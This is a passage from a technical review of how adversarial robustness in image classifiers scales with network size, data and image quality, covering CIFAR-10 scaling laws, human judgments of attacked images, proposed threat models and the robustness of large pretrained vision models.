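| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 22.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 million generated, better quality | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | 4.3 |

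The first two rows come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, the next two from *Fixing Data Augmentation* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and the last from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points with no change in network size. The gap between clean and robust accuracy, measured in points, shrank by a fifth, but the ratio of robust error to clean error grew.

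Data accounts for only part of each gain. The run with 100 million images also lasted 2.5 times as long as the run with 1 million, but gained only 1.9 points. The 2023 run lasted as long as the 100-million-image run, used half as many images, and gained another 4.6 points. Other settings differed too, but image quality probably mattered most.

Better data could also make up for a smaller network. A 36-million-parameter network trained on 20 million of the 2023 images reached 67.3%, more than the 267-million-parameter network reached with 100 million of the older images.

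In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) changed only the data. They trained a vision transformer with 85 million parameters for the same number of steps on different mixtures of real and generated images, then tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. The model reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy when trained on real images alone, compared with 94.4% and 73.6% when trained on generated images alone.

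Some of that 17-point difference must come from robust overfitting, because the team did not stop training early and trained the first network on each photograph a thousand times. The extra data greatly improved the transformer's clean and robust accuracy, but the gap between them hardly changed, at 20.3 points with real images and 20.9 with generated ones.

### A scaling law that includes image quality

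Bartoldson and colleagues tried to measure how much network size, the number of training images and image quality each contribute to robustness. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and 0 would mean the statistics match exactly.

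Cutting a diffusion model's steps from 20 to five raised the FID from 1.82 to 35.54. Two other generators scored 1.76 and 1.65, which gave seven levels of image quality in all. The study covered 233 combinations of network and dataset. With rare exceptions, each run saw each image only once, so a larger D meant more new images rather than repeats.

The fitted quantity is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images, which combines clean and attacked performance:

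L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

This is the standard formula for N parameters and D training images, except that two of its terms depend on image quality. In simplified notation, with the fitted exponents filled in,

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

The other fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poor images raise the floor E′. They also lower B′, because the model learns less from extra copies of flawed images. The formula predicted the loss well on two sets of images that the team left out of the fit.

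#### From a compute budget to a network and a dataset

Researchers usually estimate the compute for training a language model as 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their runs followed

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

with an error of at most 1%. Part of the larger constant comes from the 27 forward passes that adversarial training takes per image. The rest, about 290 FLOPs per parameter in each pass, comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in the image.

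Wide residual networks process CIFAR-10 images in three stages, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, and each stage has about four times as many parameters as the one before. On average, a parameter is therefore used at about 146 positions. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so each parameter requires about 293 FLOPs per pass, or about 7,900 over 27 passes.

A fixed budget fixes the product N·D, which we can call K = FLOPs / 7822. A larger network then has to train on fewer images. Replacing D with K/N in the formula and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

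α · A / N^α = β · B′ / D^β

Because α and β are almost equal, the size term and the data term should be almost equal too. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal values:

N* = G · K^(β/(α+β))

D* = K^(α/(α+β)) / G

with G = (αA / βB′)^(1/(α+β)). From the unrounded constants, Bartoldson and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.48 for N* and 0.52 for D*. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 10^0.48, or about 3.0, times the parameters and 10^0.52, or about 3.3, times the images. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are about 9 and 11.

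This is close to the equal split that the Chinchilla study found for language models in 2022. The optimum is fairly flat, so halving the network and training on more images to compensate takes only about 10% more compute. That may be worthwhile because the smaller network needs less compute to run.

The returns from added compute shrink quickly. Along the optimal path, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, so halving that loss takes roughly 370 times the compute.

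### Three ways of fitting the same runs

Bartoldson and colleagues call the formula above Approach 2. In Approach 1, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted a plain power law with no floor, separately for each set of images. Approach 3 keeps the floor but changes the data term to

( B/D + (Q · FID)^(κ/β) )^β

where Q and κ are further constants. Once D is large, B/D becomes negligible and the FID part takes over, so more images of the same quality stop helping. The published constants put this point at a few hundred thousand images for the worst generator and on the order of a billion for the best.

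The table compares the approaches. Its accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack and come from the team's formula, robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which closely fits runs on the best images (R² = 0.98).

| | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Exponent for images | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, images with FID 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
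| Robust accuracy at that loss | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Ceiling with FID 1.76 | none | 84% | 79% |
| Ceiling with perfect images | none | 90% | 87% |

The exponents in the first column are for images with an FID of 1.76, and those in the last are for perfect images. Under all three approaches, the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates when the images are good. With the worst images, however, Approach 1 gives exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, so most extra compute should go into a larger network.

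### Tests of the law

All three approaches implied that the 2023 record holder was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on the same budget, so it could train on about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the larger network, and 93.11% clean accuracy.

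Their largest run trained a 366-million-parameter network on 500 million images, drawn with repeats from 300 million different ones and mixed with some real photographs. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts about 73.7% for this network under PGD, which usually gives a score about a point higher than AutoAttack. So the prediction was accurate to about a point, although the run used five times as many images as any run in the main study.

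We can use the fitted constants of Approach 2 to estimate what held each network back.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Size term | Data term | Floor | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 record | 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.107 | 0.567 | 70.7% |
| Smaller network, same budget | 79 million | about 340 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.6% |
| Largest run | 366 million | 500 million | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.7% |

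The 2023 network's data term is well above its size term, so data is the tighter limit. In the smaller network, the two terms are nearly equal, as they should be at the optimum. But in all three networks, the floor is several times larger than the two terms combined.

In the largest run, perfect images would lower the floor from 0.561 to 0.48. The data term would rise slightly, so the net gain would be about 4 points of robust accuracy. Using ten times the compute on images of the present quality would gain only about 2.4 points.

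### How far the plateau depends on the formula

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect images. They put human performance at about 90% in a small study, and estimate that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times the compute of their largest run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

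The two forecasts depend more on the choice of formula than on the data. Approach 1 predicts no ceiling because its formula can't produce one. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, it predicts 88% with existing images, while Approach 2 puts the limit for those images at 84%. The runs can't show which formula is right, because the largest used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the two formulas agree too closely over the measured range.

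Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, later fitted a straight line to published CIFAR-10 results, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues, plotting AutoAttack accuracy against the logarithm of training FLOPs. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, over about three orders of magnitude. Extended far beyond the data, the line reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOPs, a hundred-thousandth of the other estimate. Accuracy can't keep rising at this rate forever, but the results so far show little sign of levelling off.

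The figure of 10³⁰ is also imprecise within Approach 2, because the curve is almost flat at that point. According to the published constants, a compute-optimal run of that size would train about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion perfect images and reach about 89%. A run with a hundredth of the compute would reach 88%, and one with a hundred-thousandth would reach about 86%.

Perfect images are an extrapolation as well, because the best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation, since no network came close to 80% accuracy. An error of 0.05 in the fitted floor would move the ceiling by almost 4 points. The floor may also partly reflect the TRADES loss, which penalizes any change in the model's confidence under attack, even when the answer stays correct. The fits are good evidence that returns are diminishing at today's scale,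 but weak evidence for any particular ceiling.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2024

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. But the leaderboard may be missing newer work, because none of the 98 models Bunzel counted in this track dates from after 2024.

The 75.3% that Bunzel lists for the most robust model belongs to a modified copy of the same network. Its developers added an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The copy scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack that replaces MeanSparse with a smoother substitute when computing gradients, so it is slightly less robust than the original. Scores for unmodified networks seem more reliable. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness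 Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) tested several leading CIFAR-10 models with a longer series of attacks, and the results were within 0.2 points of their leaderboard scores.

Stalder and colleagues came close to the record with much less compute. They add random noise to each image, smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, and train the classifier adversarially on the result. Their best network scored 74.32% under AutoAttack with about 35% of the record holder's training FLOPs. But random noise can interfere with an attack, and a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise lowered the score to 73.00%. Clean accuracy was also 3.6 points below the record holder's.

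The benefit of this preprocessing shrank as networks and training budgets grew. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn similar transformations on their own, or that all the models are approaching the same limit. Their paper is the main later study of how adversarial training scales for image classifiers. Canale studied language classifiers.

The highest robust accuracy reported so far comes from a transformer that is not on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a network with 302 million parameters on the 50 million generated images from the 2023 study and reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is 20.8 points, compared with 20.0 for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and robust error is 5.9 times clean error, compared with 4.2.

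Their smaller runs offer a rare comparison of network size and training length at similar compute.

| Network | Training length | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 2,000 epochs | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 302 million parameters | 2,000 epochs | about 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| 85 million parameters | 6,000 epochs | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
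| 302 million parameters | 10,000 epochs | about 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Training the small network three times as long gained 1.2 points, while enlarging it gained 0.9 points with slightly more compute. The longer runs reused the same 50 million generated images, and the longest used each one about eight times. Robust accuracy still kept rising without early stopping, whereas repeating a set of 50,000 photographs had caused robust overfitting.

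## Is the ceiling in the models or in the benchmark?

CIFAR-10 benchmarks score a network's answer to an attacked image against the label of the original photograph. This is fair only if no change within the allowed limit, ε, alters what the picture shows. If an attacker can turn a horse into something people call a dog within that limit, a classifier with perfect human judgment will answer "dog" and be marked wrong. A score of 100% would then be the wrong target, and the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted could come from the benchmark instead of the networks. They checked this by showing people the images that had fooled their best network.

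### The human study

The network's robust accuracy was 73.71%, meaning it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team assigned the attacked version of each of these images to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, working at their own pace, and rated their confidence as low or high. They then did the same with the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

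On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. This was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. They wanted to avoid crediting lucky guesses, since even people with low confidence were often right. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

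The team called 39% of the invalid images deceptive because most participants made the same wrong choice as the network. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

Deceptive images weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that a perfectly robust classifier can exist. The argument requires all possible images of different classes to be far apart, not just the photographs they measured. An image of a horse that people call a dog after its pixel values change by eight levels breaks this condition.

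Attacks can also produce invalid images during training. One ten-step attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which adversarial training would teach the network to label as a horse. The team suggests that developers could remove such images from training too.

### Scores with and without the invalid images

The team estimated human accuracy on the whole benchmark by assuming that people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right. The counts and the last two rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

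| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Images counted | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Network correct | 7,371 (73.71%) | 7,371 (79.49%) |
| People correct (estimate) | 9,046 (90.46%) | 8,945 (96.46%) |
| Difference in points | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Network error ÷ human error | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score by 5.8 points, more than the team's scaling law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. But the network still trails the human estimate by about 17 points. The network got all 727 invalid images wrong and people got most of them wrong, so removing them raises both scores almost equally. The ratio of the network's error rate to the human error rate goes up after the correction.

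A flawed benchmark can therefore explain why scores might level off below 100%, but not why the network does so much worse than people. People correctly classified about 83% of the 1,902 valid images that the network misclassified. Prach and Lampert would attribute this kind of gap mainly to a lack of training data.

### How far to trust the human estimate

The score of 96.46% partly reflects how the team defined validity. The team counted an image as invalid because the raters got it wrong, so removing invalid images was bound to raise the raters' score. A fairer method would have one group decide which images are valid and then test another group on them.

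People would also make some of these errors without the attack. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people misclassified about 11% of the clean versions. By the same calculation, human accuracy on the clean test set would then be about 97%, so the attack lowers human accuracy by about 6.6 points, compared with 20 for the network. The human estimate may closely match the predicted plateau partly by coincidence, because the human figure includes mistakes on clean photographs that the best ordinary networks avoid.

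The assumption about the other 7,371 images is generous to people. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes labels that 747 crowd workers gave to the clean CIFAR-10 training images, three per image. A label picked at random from the three is wrong about 17% to 18% of the time. At that error rate on the 7,371 images, the human estimate would fall to about 78%, only 4 points above the network. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the team's raters did better than the crowd workers even on clean versions of the images that fooled the network. But the raters didn't see the other attacked images, and some of those may mislead people even though they didn't fool the network.

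People also had an easier test, because the attacker targeted the network's weaknesses, not theirs. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the benchmark, well above the network. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust, since nobody had attacked it. They describe the human raters' scores as upper bounds for the same reason, so the true gap between the network and people is probably less than 17 points.

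### Attacks that change what people see

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so researchers attack networks and test whether the altered images also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They changed color values by up to 32 levels, eight times the standard ImageNet limit. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

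Participants made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation added upside down, so a loss of image quality can't explain the whole effect. In another test, neither answer was correct, so participants might see an airplane and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the attacker's target more often than chance. But people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object, so most of these images would count as valid.

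Attacks on robust networks have a much larger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs using versions of one residual network with different amounts of adversarial training. They recruited 119 online raters, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 limit of 30, attacks on a robust network changed about 90% of the answers. When an attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network had little effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

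Adversarial training seems to force the attacker to add features that people also recognize. If so, attacks may produce more invalid images as networks improve, and robust accuracy will become a poorer measure of progress near the top of the leaderboard. However, the relationship isn't steady, since the network trained at an ℓ2 limit of 3 affected people more than the one trained at 10.

These results don't show that the ImageNet benchmark has the same flaw. Changing each of an image's 150,528 color values by the standard 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6, a fifth of the limit at which 90% of answers changed. People also typically made errors as often as a robust network only when the change was about twice as large.

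Some vision researchers doubt that tiny changes to an image can fool people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture", that no such change can make people see a crocodile in a picture of bananas. The proposed limit for a tiny change is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 levels, so the invalid CIFAR-10 images don't contradict the conjecture.

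The answer options people are given can also exaggerate their agreement with networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. The CIFAR-10 raters also had to pick one of ten classes, so some deceptive images may simply have looked more like a bird than like any of the other nine.

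### What a better threat model would need

Removing invalid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, doesn't give a lasting benchmark. AutoAttack builds its images for a particular network, so people would have to check a new set for every new model.

Another option is to use a smaller radius. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that at 8/255, people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered, and suggests such attacks may be too easy to notice. But people can notice a change and still see the same object, and a smaller radius would also exclude many large but harmless changes.

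Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose measuring the direction of a change as well as its size. Motion blur can alter some color values by 240 levels and leave a fruit recognizable, while an equally large change toward another photograph replaces it. Their measure, projected displacement, is

threat(x, δ) = max over x′ of 2 · ⟨δ, x′ − x⟩ / ‖x′ − x‖²

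Here x′ ranges over 50 representative training images from each of the other classes, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the ℓ2 distance from x to x′. The dot product ⟨δ, x′ − x⟩ is large when the change δ points toward x′, and negative values count as zero. The threat reaches 1 when the change moves the image halfway toward one of these images.

On ImageNet, a threshold of 1 admitted most blur, noise and other common distortions but excluded changes that turned one photograph into another. No ℓ∞ limit did both. DreamSim, a network trained on human judgments of similarity, separated the two kinds of change about as well, but attackers can fool such networks too.

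Muthukumar and colleagues then tested six published networks, limiting the attacker by both projected displacement and an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. Robust accuracy was 7 to 13 points higher than under the ℓ∞ limit alone, but the best network scored only 32%. Part of the increase may come from a weaker attack, because the team ran AutoAttack under the ℓ∞ limit and then adjusted the result to meet the displacement limit. As in the CIFAR-10 study, excluding changes that might alter the true class removed only a small part of the networks' errors.

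Projected displacement also has a weakness, because it compares raw pixels. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical ℓ2 distance between ImageNet photographs at about 130. Relative to an image that far away, a change of length 30 has a threat of at most 0.46, so the changes that altered 90% of people's answers would probably count as safe.

A good threat model should also penalize a network for keeping its answer when a change to the image turns the object into something else, which current benchmarks reward. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits so that people read them differently. Networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks tended to agree with people less often on these images.

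Fort (2025) argues in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that evaluators should consider whether an attack changed what people see before counting it as a failure of the defense. He showed a lecture audience two images, both altered within the 8/255 limit, that had fooled a defense he helped develop. Given a short list of classes, most people made the same mistakes as the network, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea.

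Two images are very little evidence, and a defense that fails in ways people recognize can still lack robustness. A defense of the same type had 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced that to 11% with a stronger attack.

### Agreement with people outside the benchmark

Even a perfect threat model would test networks only on images close to ordinary photographs. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested images less like ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

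On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, and none did clearly better than the others. The average within each pair had to be 50% because the two networks always disagreed, but one network could still have agreed with people more often than the rest.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that networks confidently recognize vast numbers of images that people would not.

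Neither the number of parameters nor robust accuracy predicted how often a network agreed with people. With 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so this comparison could have missed a weaker benefit of scale.

### What a larger study would have to measure

A larger study of the benchmark should show independent raters a random sample of all attacked test images, including those that failed to fool the network. Other raters should judge the clean versions, to separate the effect of the attack from ordinary mistakes. Raters also need the option to answer "none of these". Reznik and colleagues' procedure is a useful model because they screened out careless participants and compared each person's answers with the majority view of the other nine.

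The study should cover several radii and networks with different levels of robustness, to find out whether the share of invalid images grows as networks improve. It should also include several attacks on each image, made with different networks, because a network gets credit only if it withstands every attack in the test, and people should have to meet a similar standard.

Such a study is feasible. If about 7% of attacked images are invalid, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 images. Each image has a clean and an attacked version, so collecting ten judgments per version takes 50,000 judgments for one network at one radius. At 168 judgments per person, as in the 2026 study, that requires about 300 participants.

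## Do larger models become robust without adversarial training?

Larger models with ordinary training are more accurate on many kinds of altered image, but they still fail almost completely when an attacker searches for the worst possible change. If ordinary training on enough data did make models robust, developers could avoid the extra compute that adversarial training requires.

### A size trend across 36 vision models

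Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models had learned from class labels, some from captions and some from images alone. The team tested them on six kinds of altered image:

- photographs with random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
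- photographs under a semi-transparent mask of circles
- photographs under semi-transparent masks of nested polygons
- objects cut out of photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- photographs with common corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object

They averaged the attack success rate within each category and then across the six. The result fell steadily with model size:

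attack success rate (%) = −13.39 × log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18

A model ten times larger therefore has a success rate about 13 points lower. On the fitted line, the rate is 42% for a model with 25 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

These changes have no size limit, so the team checked that people could still recognize the objects. Six participants sorted images into ten classes with one of the most effective masks applied, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% even at the heaviest setting. At that setting, the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

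### How much the training data matters

The corresponding fit for data is much flatter:

attack success rate (%) = −3.16 × log₁₀(training images) + 55.53

Across the 18,000-fold range of dataset sizes, the rate falls by only 13.5 points, about as much as it does with one tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together. In that fit, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5 points.

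The second figure probably understates the value of data. The table compares several models' measured rates with the rates the first formula predicts from their size.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Measured rate | Predicted from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 142 million | 10.3% | 19.9% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| EVA-02 CLIP-L | 428 million | 2 billion | 18.5% | 25.6% |
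| DFN CLIP-L | 428 million | 2 billion | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| MetaCLIP-L, full set | 428 million | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 25.6% |
| MetaCLIP-L, smaller set | 428 million | 400 million | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| BEiTv2-B, ImageNet-21K added | 86 million | 14 million | 20.1% | 34.9% |
| BEiTv2-B, ImageNet only | 86 million | 1.2 million | 25.4% | 34.9% |

The two MetaCLIP models use the same architecture and image selection method. Six times as much data lowered the rate by 2.8 points, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase. The two BEiTv2 models differ by 5.3 points, and one used roughly twelve times as much data as the other. Both effects are several times larger than the combined fit implies.

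Differences in data quality may explain the discrepancy. DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels, had the lowest rate in the study after training on 142 million carefully selected images. The SigLIP models, which learn from captions, nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many images. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted web-crawled datasets and other datasets separately, the rate in both groups fell by 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in data, but models trained on web-crawled data needed about 30 times as many images to reach the same rate. Web-crawled datasets are usually the largest, so pooling the two groups makes the benefit of extra data look smaller.

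The benefit of size can also depend on the training data. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) scored 55 ImageNet models on ten test sets, most of which contained unusual or corrupted images. Enlarging a vision transformer from 21 million to 290 million parameters raised its average score only from 34.0% to 35.4% when it was trained on ImageNet alone, but from 44.6% to 57.4% when it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

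### Worst-case attacks on the same kinds of model

In the 2025 study, Zimmerli and colleagues used only image alterations that were fixed in advance or random. They did not search for changes that would fool a particular model, and they left gradient-based attacks to future work. The overall rate averages results for mild and severe alterations. The DFN model in the table failed on 11% of images with shifted hues but on 88% of those under the heaviest circle mask.

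In *Dithering Defense* (2026), Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues ran such attacks on DINOv2, the family with the lowest rate in the 2025 study. The attacks were white-box, with an ℓ∞ limit of 3/255. A 50-step PGD attack cut the smallest model's classification accuracy from 94.9% to zero.

One study compared three model sizes on image retrieval, in which the model ranks a collection of photographs by similarity to a query. The score is mean average precision, which is 100% when all the correct photographs come first. SIA is an attack designed to keep working after the image is changed, such as by resizing or rotation.

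| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Clean score | Score under PGD | Score under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 84.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 88.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 88.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

A fourteenfold increase in model size made no practical difference to robustness. In the 2023 benchmark, ordinarily trained classifiers of different sizes also had nearly identical robustness curves under AutoAttack. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made some architectures more robust and others less robust.

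CLIP models are no more robust, despite training on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that AutoAttack reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.09% with changes of at most 1/255. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), CLIP also failed completely at both radii tested. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained CLIP models on ImageNet, with changes limited to 4/255.

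| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP-L | None | 76.6% | 0% | 76.6 |
| FARE-L | Fine-tuning on ImageNet without labels | 70.8% | 35.4% | 35.4 |
| TeCoA-L | Fine-tuning on ImageNet with labels | 74.9% | 42.5% | 32.4 |
| ΔCLIP-H | From the start, on about a billion images | 74.8% | 60.0% | 14.8 |

ΔCLIP is larger than the other three models and was trained on more images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of starting adversarial training early. But the first three models are the same size and were originally trained on the same 400 million images, and only those with adversarial training have any robustness.

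Ordinary pretraining doesn't reliably improve the results of adversarial training either. In the 2023 benchmark, an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer reached 57.4% robust accuracy starting from ImageNet-21K pretraining and 57.3% starting from scratch. A ViT-B reached 42.8% starting from CLIP's image encoder and 49.7% starting from scratch.

CLIP can also read words in a picture, so an attacker can mislead it by writing the wrong word on an image. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that such attacks hurt CLIP far more than standard models. CLIP was also more vulnerable than standard models to common pixel attacks on CIFAR-10.

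### Why average-case and worst-case robustness scale differently

A model has average-case robustness if it withstands typical changes of a given kind, such as random noise. It has worst-case robustness, which robust accuracy measures, if it withstands every allowed change. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions.

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d color values by either w or −w and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by d·ε·w. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only √d·ε·w. The attacker's shift is √d times larger, or about 388 times larger for a standard ImageNet image.

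Suppose larger models move the total further from zero. The table gives this distance as a multiple of the typical shift in the total caused by random noise that moves every color value up or down by four levels.

| Distance from zero | Failures under random noise | Smallest worst-case change that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.01 levels |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.02 levels |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.03 levels |
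| 388 | almost none | 4 levels |

Tripling the distance would take robustness to random noise from poor to nearly perfect. It would also triple the change an attacker needs, but that change would still be less than a hundredth of the four levels that the standard ImageNet test allows, so robust accuracy on that test would stay at zero.

Real networks are nonlinear but show a similar difference. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) found that ImageNet networks typically tolerate random noise on the order of √d times larger than the smallest harmful change, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave a linear example with 2,500 dimensions in which the factor was at least 15.

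Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between worst-case attacks and random noise, in which the attacker can search only within a random subset of directions. If the decision boundary is fairly flat, the input has d dimensions and the subset has m, the attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the smallest one that causes an error. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum, compared with 388 times for random noise on an ImageNet image.

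Training data probably widens the difference. A larger collection of photographs contains more styles, lighting conditions and partly hidden objects, so more of the test distortions resemble something in it. In the 2025 study, the success rate fell much faster with dataset size for artistic images than for noise and blur, and Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large datasets already include such art. Ordinary datasets don't contain perturbations computed against the model, so ordinary training doesn't stop it from relying on faint patterns that an attacker can erase. Salvatore and colleagues found that even CLIP confidently accepts images that vary in almost every possible direction.

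Belousov and colleagues tested a defense called dithering, and their results fit this account. Dithering reduces each color channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels, which disrupts a precisely aligned perturbation. With three levels per channel, it raised retrieval scores under SIA to 72.0% for the smallest DINOv2 model, 82.8% for the middle one and 88.9% for the largest. On clean images, it lowered the smallest model's score by 7.3 points and the largest model's by only 0.3. Larger models seem to tolerate the remaining distortion better once it is no longer precisely tailored to them.

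The attacks in this size comparison did not account for the dithering. Adapting SIA to the dithering lowered the smallest model's score from 72.0% to 67.6%. The team did not run the adapted attack on the larger models, so their lead may shrink against an attacker who knows about the defense.

Adversarial training can also improve worst-case robustness while reducing average-case robustness. In the 2023 benchmark, it gave the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L 60.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but lowered its average score on the ten other test sets from 51.0% to 44.4%. A developer who needs both kinds of robustness therefore has to test for each separately.

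### Reward models of three sizes

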